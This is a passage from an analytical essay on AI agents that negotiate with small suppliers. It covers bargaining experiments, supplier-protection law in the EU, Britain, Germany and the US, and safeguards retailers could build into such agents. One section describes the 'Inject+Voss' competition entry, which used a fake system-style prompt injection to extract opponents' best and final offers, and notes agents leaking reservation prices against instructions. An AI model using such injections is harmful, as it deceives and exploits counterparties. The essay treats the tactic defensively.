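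Sellers accepted such contracts in 1.4% of negotiations and buyers in 5.1%. A seller only had to check that the payment covered its costs, while a buyer had to estimate how much it would sell. A cart repairer can make the seller's check just as easily if she knows her costs.

Language models acting as sellers are more likely to make mistakes under pressure. In Zhu's experiments, sellers agreed to prices below cost in 0.3% of cases with o4-mini and 7.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. When the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, the seller should always have refused, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose to almost 18.5%. A small supplier faces a similar situation when a retailer asks for more than the supplier can afford.

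Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. A few lines of ordinary code can block any price below a set minimum, even if the model has agreed to it. Choosing the minimum is harder for a dependent supplier, because it depends on what happens if there is no deal, which only the owner can judge. If the cart firm without other customers blocks every price below its $80,000 cost, it will turn down $75,000 and lose $15,000 from having no contract, instead of $5,000 on the job.

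#### Keeping a secret

A small supplier would least want the retailer to learn her lowest acceptable price. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, sellers' agents often revealed this price early on, against their instructions.

A hostile agent can try to trick its opponent into revealing its best and final offer. "Inject+Voss", an entry in the negotiation competition, tried this with a prompt injection, a text that gets a language model to follow someone else's orders. It sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the system, asking them to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final one, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparts were among the least satisfied. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, its creator worked for a company that provides AI negotiation to major corporations.

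The owner can reduce this risk by leaving her true minimum out of the model's instructions. She can give the model a higher target and keep the minimum in the separate code that approves or blocks a deal. The same trick can also work on retailers that bargain through language models, but not on scripted agents, which don't follow instructions from the chat.

#### What to tell the agent

Telling an agent to be tough may achieve little. In Project Deal, sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their asking prices, which were $26 higher on average. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices for sellers or buyers. Herold's competitive chatbot got better terms, but it was bargaining with people, who may be easier to wear down than a language model. For a supplier's agent, a well-chosen opening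 price is probably more useful than a harsh tone.

An agent's patience can matter more. Liang and Xu compared four factors, and patience accounted for 90% of the differences those factors explained in how agents divided the surplus. But the four factors, which didn't include the company that made the model, together explained only about 15% of the total variation.

An owner can tell her agent to bargain as though she could wait longer than she can. When waiting was moderately costly for the seller, seven of the nine models got her a better result if the instructions gave her patience as 0.9 instead of its true value, 0.7. But the experiment also gave the buyer's agent the 0.9 figure as a fact. A real retailer would have to be convinced, and one that sees a supplier pay every month to get its money early has good reason to doubt that the supplier can wait.

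A dependent supplier can lose its contract if its agent bargains too stubbornly. In Zhu's experiments, GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but lost so many deals that several other models made more in total. The cart firm without other customers has more to lose from a failed deal than the firm with them. A supplier's agent should therefore bargain less aggressively the more its owner depends on the buyer, which is also what a retailer would want.

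For many small firms, it would be safer to have a language model do the arithmetic and leave the negotiation to the owner. From the freezer-repair firm's accounts, a model could work out in a minute what each of the retail chain's three packages would cost the firm. It could also draft a counteroffer, but would have no power to accept anything. The owner still couldn't learn from the model whether the chain would keep the old contract if she said no.

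## Which laws protect small suppliers, and do they reach automated campaigns?

If the owner of the freezer-repair firm turns down the supermarket chain's request, the chain can usually drop her when her contract runs out, and in most countries it doesn't have to give a reason. A firm that sells the chain frozen peas may have more protection, because Europe, Britain and Australia have special rules for firms that supply food to big retailers. These rules don't cover freezer repair.

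### Food suppliers in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/633* (2019), which is in force, lists trading practices that every member state must ban in the food supply chain. It protects a supplier only if the buyer is in a higher turnover band than the supplier.

| Supplier's yearly turnover | Buyer's turnover must exceed |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | €2 million |
| €2 million to €10 million | €10 million |
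| €10 million to €50 million | €50 million |
| €50 million to €150 million | €150 million |
| €150 million to €350 million | €350 million |

A retailer with billions in sales is above all the directive's turnover bands, so the directive protects any of its food suppliers with a turnover of up to €350 million. Lawmakers chose turnover as an approximation of bargaining power because it lets firms predict whether they have rights. But turnover doesn't measure how much a supplier depends on the retailer, so a bakery that gets 5% of its sales from the retailer has the same rights as one that gets 80%.

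Buyers must pay for perishable food within 30 days and for other food within 60. If deliveries are regular, the count can start at the end of the delivery period, which counts as a month at most, so a supplier of non-perishable food may wait about 90 days for goods it delivered on the first of the month. The parties can't agree on a longer wait. Suppose the supplier that chose 75 days in Pactum's illustration made biscuits and invoiced a large European retailer at the end of each month. The retailer would break the law by paying on day 75, even though the supplier picked that term from a menu.

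The directive gives suppliers much less protection on price, which they can negotiate freely with buyers. A buyer may not change the price or the payment terms unilaterally, but in a campaign the buyer asks the supplier to agree. The directive therefore allows a request for 3% off, however much the supplier depends on the buyer.

The ban on retaliation doesn't help much either. It protects suppliers that exercise their contractual or legal rights, for example by complaining to the authorities. A biscuit maker that refuses a discount halfway through a fixed contract is arguably exercising its right to the agreed price. But it has no right to a new contract when that one ends, and the retailer can say it has found a cheaper source, so a dependent supplier still has reason to worry about refusing.

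### Britain's grocery code

The *Groceries Supply Code of Practice* (2009) binds 14 retailers, each with more than £1 billion in annual UK grocery sales. It protects their direct suppliers of any size, so a multinational soft drinks company has the same rights as a cheese maker with four employees. The retailers must deal with suppliers fairly, in good faith and "without duress", and must recognise that suppliers need certainty about the risks and costs of trading.

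The Code doesn't regulate prices, and the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Code Confident pack*, a guide for suppliers, lists pricing as outside the Adjudicator's remit. But a retailer can break the Code by the way it asks for money. It may not even request a retrospective change to a supply agreement unless the agreement already contains detailed rules for such a change and the cause is outside the retailer's control.

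This could matter for one kind of campaign that Pactum offers, in which an agent asks a buyer's whole supplier base for a discount at the end of the quarter or year. If a British supermarket ran such a campaign with its food suppliers, asking for 2% off goods already delivered would normally breach the Code, even if the supplier was happy to agree. The request would not be retrospective if it covered only next month's orders.

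Short deadlines have also caused trouble. In a 2017 case described in FSP's *Groceries Code Adjudicator issues “Code clarification” regarding Asda*, the supermarket chain Asda asked suppliers for large contributions to keep its business, and gave some of them 24 hours to agree. Asda accepted that parts of the project had broken the Code. An agent that lets suppliers answer the following week avoids this problem, unless the buyer sets a tight deadline for the campaign.

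The Code does more than the EU directive for a supplier who is afraid to refuse. A retailer may stop buying from a supplier, or cut its orders significantly, only for "genuine commercial reasons", and must first give reasonable notice and written reasons. The supplier can ask a more senior buyer to review the decision and can discuss it with the retailer's compliance officer. A cheaper rival is presumably a genuine commercial reason, so a biscuit maker who refuses a discount could still lose the contract. But she would have some time to find other customers, and a person would have to explain the decision to her.

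### Whether British suppliers feel protected

According to the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), 32% of suppliers surveyed early in 2026 had experienced at least one problem covered by the Code, up from 30% a year earlier but down from 79% in the first survey in 2014. On average, 92% of suppliers said that a retailer mostly or consistently followed the Code, with results ranging from 69% for Amazon to 98% for Waitrose.

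The results were worse on the question closest to informal restraint, which asked whether a retailer conducted the relationship fairly, in good faith and without duress. Among Waitrose's suppliers, 88% agreed, but only 50% of Amazon's did. Some suppliers evidently think a retailer can mostly follow the Code and still not treat them fairly.

The survey had 2,689 responses, mostly from direct suppliers. They chose whether to take part, and the retailers encouraged them to, so the results may not represent all suppliers. The improvement since 2014 is too large to dismiss, though the survey doesn't prove the Code caused it.

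Many suppliers still don't dare to complain. In 2026, 60% were willing to report a problem to the Adjudicator, the highest share so far. Of the rest, 38%, or about 15% of all suppliers surveyed, feared that the retailer would find out and that their business would suffer. The fear has some basis. The British government's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* reports that in 2025, 28% of direct suppliers said that raising an issue had harmed the relationship, although all the retailers had promised that it wouldn't.

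The Adjudicator can fine a retailer up to 1% of its UK turnover but had not fined any by the time of the government's review. Supporters of the present approach say this shows the threat of a fine works, and critics say it shows retailers have little to fear.

Australia's penalties are heavier. Its Food and Grocery Code became mandatory in April 2025 for supermarket companies and wholesalers with yearly revenue above A$5 billion, which at the time meant Coles, Woolworths, Aldi and the wholesaler Metcash. For the most serious breaches, a court can impose a penalty of A$10 million, three times the gain from the breach or 10% of yearly turnover, whichever is greatest. The companies must act in good faith towards their suppliers. The earlier voluntary code had the same aim, as *Up for review and looking ahead* notes, but it bound only the companies that signed up.

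### Who repairs the freezers?

The British code covers only groceries for resale. It protects a firm that sells floor cleaner for a supermarket's shelves, but not one that sells the same cleaner for mopping the supermarket's own floors. The best-documented automated campaigns, including Walmart Canada's pilot, began with purchases that were not for resale, the kind the code doesn't cover.

The table shows how the European rules apply to four small firms that sell to a large retailer. It includes the general late-payment laws, which cover nearly all trade between businesses.

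| What the firm sells | EU food directive | British grocery code | EU and UK late-payment laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits for the shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floor cleaner for the shelf | No | Yes | Yes |
| Floor cleaner for the retailer's own use | No | No | Yes |
| Freezer repairs | No | No | Yes |

Weather, perishable goods and the living standards of farmers, all cited in the directive's preamble, are reasons to treat food differently. A grower with a field of ripe lettuce can't wait for a better offer. But a repair firm can't store its work either, and if its crew is idle on Tuesday, the owner loses that day's income for good. As with many food suppliers, the case for protecting her rests on her dependence on the retailer.

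The late-payment laws give the printing firm's owner some protection, though less than a food supplier gets. Under EU Directive 2011/7, a contract between businesses may not set a payment period longer than 60 days unless the parties expressly agree and the term isn't "grossly unfair" to the supplier. Britain's Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act has a similar rule. A campaign that moves the firm from 30 days to 60 therefore stays within the limit. At 90 days, the firm would have expressly agreed by signing, so the owner would have to argue that the term was grossly unfair.

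A supplier can also charge interest when the retailer pays late, at eight percentage points above the central bank's rate. A small firm that hopes for more work may prefer not to charge its biggest customer. The British government proposed stricter limits in July 2025, including a maximum payment term of 60 days and fines for persistent late payers. A fixed cap would suit an automated campaign, because a buyer can enter it as a limit. It could also backfire if it covered only small suppliers, as happened in Chile.

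### America's law on price discrimination

The United States has no general counterpart to the European food codes. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 was meant mainly to protect small shops, not small suppliers, from the power of big retailers. It forbids sellers to charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods when this may harm competition, and forbids buyers to knowingly induce or receive such discriminatory prices.

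The Act covers only goods, so it doesn't apply to the freezer firm's repairs. It probably doesn't apply to the printing firm's shelf labels either, because giving one retailer cheaper labels would hardly harm competition between retailers.

For a biscuit maker, the Act could even be an extra burden. Suppose she gives a large retailer 3% off after a campaign but charges a competing grocer the old price for the same biscuits. If the difference might harm competition and she has no defence, such as lower costs of serving the large retailer or a need to match a competitor's offer, she has discriminated unlawfully. The retailer is liable only if it knew enough about the situation. She could tell the agent that she can't legally give a discount she doesn't offer others, but that helps only if the agent passes her message to someone who understands it.

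Such a case would be unusual, because the government rarely enforced the Act for decades. The Federal Trade Commission sued two very large sellers under it, the alcohol distributor Southern Glazer's in December 2024 and PepsiCo a month later, but dropped the PepsiCo case in May 2025.

### The EDEKA "wedding rebates"

Unlike the food codes, German competition law protects dependent suppliers in any industry. A large buyer may not ask suppliers that depend on it for benefits it cannot objectively justify. German lawyers call this rule the "tapping prohibition" (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *EDEKA wedding rebates*, 2018). Its best-known test involved a retailer that wanted to align two sets of supplier contracts.

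EDEKA, Germany's largest food retailer, took over about 2,300 stores from the discount chain Plus. According to Noerr's *Some aspects of Edeka’s request for “wedding rebates” were abusive* (2018), it then held special negotiations with more than 500 suppliers in early 2009. It compared its own terms with those Plus had and asked for whichever were better. People called the discounts wedding rebates because the suppliers were in effect paying for a marriage between two of their customers.

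The Bundeskartellamt (2018), Germany's competition authority, describes the three demands that reached the Federal Court of Justice. EDEKA wanted individual terms that had been more favourable to Plus, including some that had applied only temporarily, well before the takeover. It also wanted its payment terms adjusted to those of Plus and a contribution from suppliers to the cost of refurbishing stores, which it called a "partnership reimbursement".

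Picking out individual terms from different contracts can be unfair to a supplier. Suppose a wine maker gives one chain a 2% discount for paying within 10 days, and charges another full price but gives it 60 days to pay. Either contract makes sense, because the first chain gives up credit in return for its discount. If one chain buys the other and demands both the 2% discount and 60 days to pay, it is demanding a combination the wine maker never agreed to give anyone.

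The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, couldn't easily examine every EDEKA supplier, so it used the four largest producers of sparkling wine as a sample, according to its *Statement of objections issued against EDEKA for use of "wedding rebates"*. In July 2014 it decided that EDEKA had abused its position, but it imposed no fine, as Mondaq's *German Federal Cartel Office cracks down on wedding rebates* notes. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf annulled the decision in November 2015. Mondaq's *Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf overrules decision on EDEKA's wedding rebates* reports that the judges saw the rebates as the result of negotiations.

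In January 2018 the Federal Court of Justice sided with the authority on all three demands. Its reasoning about dependence resembles the bargaining theory used for the cart-repair firm. In *EDEKA “Wedding rebates”*, Kahmann and Janutta (2018) explain that the suppliers would have lost 10% to 40% of their turnover without EDEKA, while EDEKA would have lost very little without them. Even the country's biggest wine producers could therefore be dependent suppliers.

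The ruling also made the ban easier to enforce. According to Mondaq's *German Supreme Court issues landmark ruling on unfair trading practices*, it removed the need to prove a separate abuse of power and made demands harder for buyers to justify. Since 2017 the statute has required courts to consider whether the buyer gave an understandable reason for its demand and whether the benefit demanded was in proportion to that reason. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said that "hard bargaining is admissible" under the ban.

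A supplier elsewhere in Europe may not have this protection. EU competition law covers only dominant companies, as Wolters Kluwer's *EDEKA “Wedding rebates”* points out, and the German authority never considered EDEKA dominant. A few other countries have their own rules on economic dependence, though.

### The same task for an agent

Pactum sells a campaign for a similar situation. After an acquisition, an agent contacts the acquired company's suppliers and negotiates to bring them onto the buyer's standard terms. Pactum claims this takes four to six weeks for 500 suppliers, instead of six to 12 months. In its example, one supplier's payment terms go from 30 days to 60.

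Such a campaign is not unlawful in itself. A company that inherits 500 contracts with different deadlines has good reasons to want one set of terms, and fewer exceptions may help suppliers get paid on time. Moving every contract to a standard that existed before the takeover also differs from taking the best term from each old contract or charging suppliers for new store interiors.

If a supplier in Germany depends on the buyer, though, the reason for the request would matter. Wanting all contracts to match is a reason to give every supplier the same payment terms, but not to set them at 60 days, since the contracts would match just as well at 30. The buyer would need a further reason for the longer period, or could offer something in return. An agent that offers faster payment in exchange for a discount, or more orders in exchange for later payment, can justify its request more easily than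 one that offers nothing.

The buyer would also need to know which suppliers depend on it. EDEKA's opponents were well-known companies with lawyers. A campaign to 500 firms might include one like the shelving manufacturer, whose dependence wouldn't appear in the buyer's file. The German ban could protect that manufacturer even though it sells no food, but the manufacturer would have to know about the law and be willing to use it against the customer that keeps the firm in business.

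EDEKA's suppliers waited nine years from the first demands to the final ruling. An agent can finish a campaign long before an authority decides whether to open a case, so the ruling is more useful to a buyer planning a campaign than to a small firm that has just received a demand by email.

### Can software bargain in good faith?

The British code requires "a Retailer" to deal fairly, in good faith and without duress, whichever buyer, contractor or program it uses. Because these duties fall on the retailer, a supermarket can't escape the Code by pointing out that its agent has no intentions.

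Duress is the easier of the two ideas to apply, because it concerns the pressure on the supplier. The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Code clarification* on lump-sum payments describes how the supermarket chain Morrisons asked suppliers for money in 2015. Some suppliers reported clear signs that they would suffer if they didn't pay, perhaps by losing their place on the shelves. The Adjudicator concluded that requests with this implication were really requirements. An email from an automated agent could carry the same implication, and a retailer that sent it to 1,000 suppliers would repeat the breach with each one.

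An email that implies no threat is a harder case. The biscuit maker may still be afraid to refuse her biggest customer, but the retailer probably hasn't put her under duress by asking politely.

The British code makes this easier for the supplier when the retailer makes certain demands. For instance, a retailer may not "Require" her to contribute to marketing costs unless her contract provides for it. If she pays, the retailer must prove that she was responding to ordinary commercial pressures. Pressure from the retailer counts as ordinary only if it involves no duress, is transparent and objectively justifiable, and treats similar cases alike. An agent should do well on the last condition, since it applies the same settings to everyone. But the test doesn't cover requests for a plain discount on future orders, which many campaigns make.

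Whether a retailer acted in good faith may depend on what it knew. Suppose the biscuit maker types into the chat that a 3% discount would put her out of business. The agent stores the message and offers her 2% instead, and nobody at the retailer reads the exchange. A human buyer who heard this and kept pushing for a discount might be acting in bad faith. No published decision under the Code has settled whether a retailer "knows" what a supplier has written if the message is in its database but no employee has read it. A retailer shouldn't gain a legal advantage by arranging for nobody to read its suppliers' messages, but an Adjudicator or a court would have to establish that.

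The duty to train staff has a clearer gap because it covers only the retailer's employees. *The Groceries (Supply Chain Practices) Market Investigation Order 2009*, which put the British code into force, requires each retailer to train members of its buying team when they join and again every year. According to the *GSCOP Explanatory Note*, the team includes employees who interpret or apply the Code, and their managers. The manager who sets a campaign's limits for food suppliers would therefore need the training, but the software vendor's staff, who may write the script and advise on the opening offer, would not.

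A supermarket that replaced ten buyers with an agent and one manager could go from eleven trained people to one and still meet the Code's training requirement. That might be enough if the manager knew the Code well and checked the agent's script against it. But the drafters presumably expected training to influence thousands of separate conversations, and when an agent negotiates, training can only influence the agent's settings.

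The regulator can close part of this gap by directing a retailer, under the order, to make sure that any "director, employee or agent" complies. Legally, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the word could cover a vendor but not the program. The Code also requires each supplier to have a named senior buyer who will review decisions on request, so a biscuit maker who can't resolve a problem through the chat window can write to a person.

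The Adjudicator already looks at companies' systems as well as their conversations with suppliers. An investigation into delayed payments by Amazon began in June 2025 and was still going on when the annual report appeared in July 2026. It examines how the company records deliveries, processes payments and uses disputed deductions in negotiations.

### What the records could prove

The Morrisons case also shows how hard it can be to find out what human buyers have asked for. When the Adjudicator first passed on a report of a lump-sum request in 2014, Morrisons investigated and found no evidence. A year later, after more reports, the company reviewed 66,000 emails, interviewed staff and accepted that 19 requests had broken the Code. Another 25 requests had led to deals in which the supplier got something in return. No supplier had complained to Morrisons itself.

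Much of that search would be unnecessary if an agent had conducted the negotiations. An investigator could use the log of offers that Pactum's software keeps to list every supplier that gave a discount on past orders or received nothing in return. In a case like EDEKA's, the authority could examine the requests to all 500 suppliers instead of relying on a sample of four.

The settings might reveal even more than the messages. If a retailer told its agent to ask for more from suppliers that had borrowed against their invoices, the instruction would still be in the system. Tesco's buyers revealed their motives in emails that a more careful employee would not have written, but a program can only follow instructions that someone has entered. A retailer could still hide the same purpose behind a harmless-looking rule, such as asking for more from every supplier that had accepted early payment.

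The record has limits as evidence. It shows that the biscuit maker clicked "accept" after four minutes, but not whether she was afraid to refuse. It also leaves out anything that happened elsewhere. If a store manager phones her the next day and hints that head office is reviewing its biscuit range, the log will show only a polite negotiation.

The retailer also controls the records. Under the British order, suppliers can ask for the written terms of their agreements, which the retailer must keep for 12 months after an agreement ends. This right doesn't clearly cover rejected offers, and it certainly doesn't cover the agent's settings or what other suppliers received. The regulators can demand more, but somebody usually has to alert them first, and the suppliers with the most to lose may stay silent. Suppliers can at least save their own copy of the chat, which is better evidence than their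 memory of a phone call.

Good records also help an honest retailer show that it gave every supplier ten days to answer, accepted refusals and treated similar firms alike. This would help where the retailer bears the burden of proof, as it does for some demands under the British code. The EU directive leaves the burden of proof to national law.

### The EU AI Act and the regulators

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 barely addresses bargaining between businesses. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring staff or assessing a person's creditworthiness, and negotiating with suppliers isn't one of them.

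Two other parts of the Act come closer to covering these negotiations. One requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act scheduled this duty to begin in August 2026. A biscuit maker negotiating by chat is a person even if her business is a company, so she should learn that she is talking to software, but she wouldn't learn whose gain it is trying to maximise or how much more it could concede.

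The Act also bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", if it distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The ban protects people rather than companies, and the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation. Depending on one customer is arguably another, but it would be hard to apply the ban to a request for 2% off. A self-employed repairer who lost her livelihood might have a better argument than a limited company.

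A simple agent may not count as AI under the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Pactum combines such rules with language models, so its status could depend on how a court divides up the product. If the rules alone fell outside the Act, a scripted agent could press a supplier as hard as a language model would and be subject to fewer duties.

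No regulator appears to have issued a statement on automated supplier negotiation. The British Adjudicator met all 14 retailers in May and June 2026, and the published record of those meetings (Groceries Code Adjudicator, 2026) covers the training and monitoring of buyers but doesn't mention AI. In the government's review, some respondents wanted the Code to cover "algorithmic purchasing" and other modern practices, such as just-in-time deliveries, but the government's conclusions don't take up the suggestion.

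## Can restraint be written into the system?

A retailer sets its agent's limits itself, so it can go easier on weak suppliers without a law requiring it. It can evidently also select suppliers by size. In Pactum's illustration of a tail-spend campaign, the agent writes to 1,240 suppliers that each sell the buyer less than $250,000 a year. The campaign includes these firms because their contracts are small, but a retailer could use the same filter to exclude them.

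### Eight rules and the data they need

| Rule | Data it needs | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out firms below a certain size | The supplier's yearly sales or number of employees | Data providers, with gaps |
| Leave out firms that depend on the buyer | The buyer's share of the supplier's sales | The supplier |
| Cap the total change in terms each year | Old and new terms, and an assumed borrowing rate | The buyer |
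| Never lengthen payment for small firms | The supplier's size and present terms | The buyer and data providers |
| Give something in return for every concession | The value of each term to the supplier | The supplier |
| Stop after one refusal | A record of refusals | The buyer |
| Offer a person on request | A record of requests | The buyer |
| Check that the supplier still makes money | The supplier's costs | The supplier |

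A retailer could adopt the yearly cap, the limit of one refusal and the offer of a person straight away, using its own records.

A retailer that requires its agent to give something in return has to decide what to compare the new deal with. In one of Pactum's examples, a supplier accepts later payment "in exchange for a better discount", which presumably means that the agent asks for a smaller discount than it otherwise would. Compared with the old contract, the supplier may still be paid later and paid less, with nothing in return. The rule protects suppliers only if it compares the new deal with the old contract, not with the agent's opening request.

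### Two rules as formulas

An agent that takes everything a supplier will bear maximises the buyer's gain, B(x), as long as the supplier's gain over its outside option, S(x), isn't negative. The yearly cap and the check against losses add two constraints:

maximise B(x), subject to

S(x) ≥ 0

d + r × t ÷ 365 ≤ k

P(x) ≥ C(x)

In the cap, d is the discount as a share of the price, t is the number of extra days the supplier waits for payment, r is the supplier's cost of borrowing, and k is the most the retailer will take in a year. In the loss check, P(x) is the yearly price under the new terms and C(x) is the supplier's yearly cost of doing the work, including interest while it waits for payment.

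Suppose k is 1%. At a borrowing rate of 15%, 30 extra days cost the supplier 1.2% of the price, so the agent couldn't ask for them even without a discount. At 8.5%, they cost 0.7%, so the agent could also ask for a discount of up to 0.3%. The retailer should assume a fairly high rate, because a low one understates the cost to the firms that find it hardest to borrow. It also has to count every concession agreed in the past twelve months, or it could take 1% in March and another 1% in September.

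The cap usually stops the agent much sooner than the loss check does. The cart-repair firm with no other customers would accept $65,000 a year for work that now earns it $100,000. The loss check stops the agent at $80,000, the firm's cost of doing the work, while a 1% cap stops it at $99,000.

But a cap can't protect a supplier forever. If an agent took 1% off the printing firm's price every year and costs stayed the same, the price would be 7.7% lower after eight years. The firm's margin started at 8%, so a ninth cut would leave it working at a loss, and the loss check would block that cut.

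### What the retailer gives up

The printing firm sells the retailer $200,000 of labels and signs a year, makes a profit of $16,000 and borrows at 15%, while the retailer borrows at 5%. Without any protective rule, the firm accepts a 3% discount and payment on day 60 instead of day 30. The table shows how each rule would change the deal if the retailer adopted it alone.

| Rule | Resulting deal | Retailer's yearly gain | Firm's yearly profit |
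|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% off, payment on day 60 | $6,822 | $7,534 |
| Check that the firm still makes money | 3% off, payment on day 60 | $6,822 | $7,534 |
| No later payment for small firms | 3% off, payment on day 30 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Cap of 1% a year | 1% off, payment on day 30 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| Something of at least equal value in return | 0.5% off, payment on day 10 | $452 | $16,644 |
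| Leave the firm out | Old terms | $0 | $16,000 |

Keeping payment at 30 days is the best value, since it costs the retailer $822 and saves the firm $2,466. The cap costs the retailer $4,822 and leaves the firm $6,466 better off than with no rule. Leaving the firm out altogether is worse for both than a fair exchange.

### Finding the dependent suppliers

A retailer can roughly estimate how much a supplier depends on it. It pays the shelving manufacturer $2 million a year. If firms in that trade typically sell about $170,000 per employee, a firm with fifteen employees sells about $2.5 million, so the retailer probably accounts for around 80% of its sales. This method fails for firms that use many subcontractors, and it doesn't show how quickly a firm could replace the retailer.

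The retailer could also ask suppliers how much they depend on it, but they have reasons to mislead it. A supplier that believes the retailer will spare dependent firms may exaggerate its dependence. One that doesn't believe this may hide its dependence, since admitting to it would invite a tougher demand.

Exempting dependent suppliers could be expensive if other firms falsely claimed hardship. In the campaign described earlier, 600 suppliers with average contracts of $100,000 gave discounts worth $900,000 a year, and sparing the twenty dependent ones would have cost $60,000. If another 100 firms falsely claimed to be dependent and would otherwise have given the average 1.5%, the retailer would lose a further $150,000. It could ask for a letter from the supplier's accountant stating the retailer's share of sales. The sign-makers would be unlikely to pay for a false letter to avoid a $300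 discount. Offering dependent firms a lower cap instead of a full exemption would also make lying less profitable.

Honest suppliers' main worry is that the retailer might use the answer against them. An independent firm could collect the accountants' letters and tell the retailer only which suppliers to leave out. That list would still reveal which suppliers were dependent, unless the firm added others at random.

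The loss check has the same problem, because a supplier that reveals its costs also reveals how low its price could go. A calculator on the negotiation page could let the owner enter her margin and borrowing rate and see how each package would affect her profit, without sending the figures to the retailer. She could still accept a ruinous deal, but she would do so knowingly.

### When protection costs small firms orders

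A rule that covers only small suppliers makes them slightly more expensive to buy from. If the retailer pays small printers on day 30 and large ones on day 60, buying $200,000 of signs from a small printer costs $822 more a year, equivalent to a 0.4% higher price. A buyer comparing two close quotes might choose the large printer for that reason. The small suppliers in Chile lost orders after a retailer agreed to pay them 60 days sooner, though that was a much bigger change.

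Applying the same 1% cap to suppliers of every size would avoid this, and the retailer wouldn't need to know which ones were dependent. But the 600 suppliers that gave $900,000 could give at most $600,000 under the cap, so the retailer would give up at least $300,000, five times as much as by sparing only the twenty dependent firms. Pactum warns that a standardised approach probably "leaves money on the table".

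The retailer could instead protect small suppliers only when it renegotiates existing contracts. A small printer would then compete for new work on the same terms as a large one and keep those terms once it had won. Some buyers might still prefer a supplier they could press for better terms later, but this disadvantage to small suppliers would be less immediate than the one created by a shorter payment deadline.

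### One refusal, and a person to talk to

Repeated requests can wear a supplier down. If a supplier has a one-in-five chance of giving in to each request, it has a 59% chance of giving in to at least one of four. A retailer could use Pactum's one-click relaunch only for suppliers it never reached, and wait a year before asking again those that declined, unless they reopened the talks themselves.

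Letting suppliers ask for a person would cost the retailer little. If 50 of 1,000 suppliers asked, and each conversation took an hour of a buyer's time at $100, the retailer would spend $5,000 on these conversations in a campaign that saves it $900,000. The buyer would need the authority to change the deal, or the supplier would only be repeating herself. Elena Revilla and Maria Jesus Saenz, in the MIT CTL article, argue that the company is responsible for its software's mistakes and should have procedures for review and redress.

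GEP (2026), which sells procurement software, treats a supplier's request for human help as a sign that the negotiation page has confused her. It advises buyers to track response times, completion rates and how often suppliers ask for a person. A buyer could reduce these requests by hiding the button suppliers use to make them. Clear pages do help suppliers, but buyers can't tell from any of these measures whether a supplier could afford the deal.

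### Does restraint pay?

Pactum argues that treating small suppliers fairly makes the supply chain more resilient, helps the buyer's reputation and saves money in the long run. The gain in resilience is the easiest of these benefits to estimate, and it is small for suppliers that the retailer can replace.

Suppose replacing the printing firm would cost the retailer $20,000, including misprints while the new supplier learned the job. If keeping payment at 30 days cut the firm's risk of bankruptcy by 0.6 percentage points, as the French payment law did for hauliers, the retailer would save an average of $120 a year in replacement costs, far less than the $822 it gives up. Replacing the firm would have to cost about $137,000 for the savings to cover the $822. A printer of shelf labels probably isn't that hard to replace, though some suppliers are, such as the only firm that makes a part for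 an old conveyor system.

Trust may be worth more. The supermarket chain would not have discovered that a longer guarantee suited the freezer firm if the owner had not shown which package she preferred. An owner who expects the chain to use her answers against her may give misleading ones.

A published cap could also keep prices down, because a supplier that knows the retailer will never ask for more than 1% off has less reason to pad its quotes.

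The purchasing manager who sets the limits may not want them. Her employer judges her on this year's savings, while the benefits of trust come later and may show up in another department's budget. A software vendor that earns a share of the first year's savings also has little reason to want limits. The retailer could lower the manager's target by the expected cost of the limits, or let its finance department set them. Pactum's software estimates savings before launch, so the manager could run the estimate with and without the dependent suppliers and show her boss the difference. If it were $60,000 out of $900,000, her boss might well agree to leave those suppliers out.

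### Rules or the model's own judgement

A language model might hold back without any of these rules if its developer had trained it to consider the people it deals with. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated. But it favours rules where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

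All of these conditions can apply to a campaign. A bad deal could close the shelving manufacturer, language models have bargained erratically in tests, and a supplier could invent a hardship to get concessions from a sympathetic model. Rules are also easier to test, as Anthropic acknowledges. A retailer can verify a 1% cap by reading the settings. To find out how considerate a model is, the retailer would have to test it on hundreds of invented suppliers and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed models.

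Judgement is more useful for exceptions. If the owner of the printing firm writes that a flood has ruined her paper stock, no rule about discounts covers it, but a language model can recognise that this is a bad time to ask for one. The retailer could let the model pause the negotiation itself and have a person decide on any exemption, since that person can ask for a photograph of the damage.

#### What the developers' documents say

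In their text of January 21, 2026, Askell and colleagues say that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests". They distinguish principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests it should still take into account. They also tell Claude to follow a business's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, and to be more careful the more harm the instructions could do. Asking a supplier for 3% off is ordinary business, so Claude would presumably follow an instruction to do it.

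A chat window could confuse these roles, because the supplier types where a user normally would and the constitution counts users as principals. A retailer that deployed Claude this way would need to state in its instructions that the person typing is the other party.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. One of its five core values is care, which includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and this would cover a supplier. Another passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), instructs the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless told otherwise. A supplier's closure would be a side effect of a discount, but its lost profit arguably would not, since the discount is what the retailer asked for. Since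 the revision, users can also explicitly override the principle of controlling side effects.

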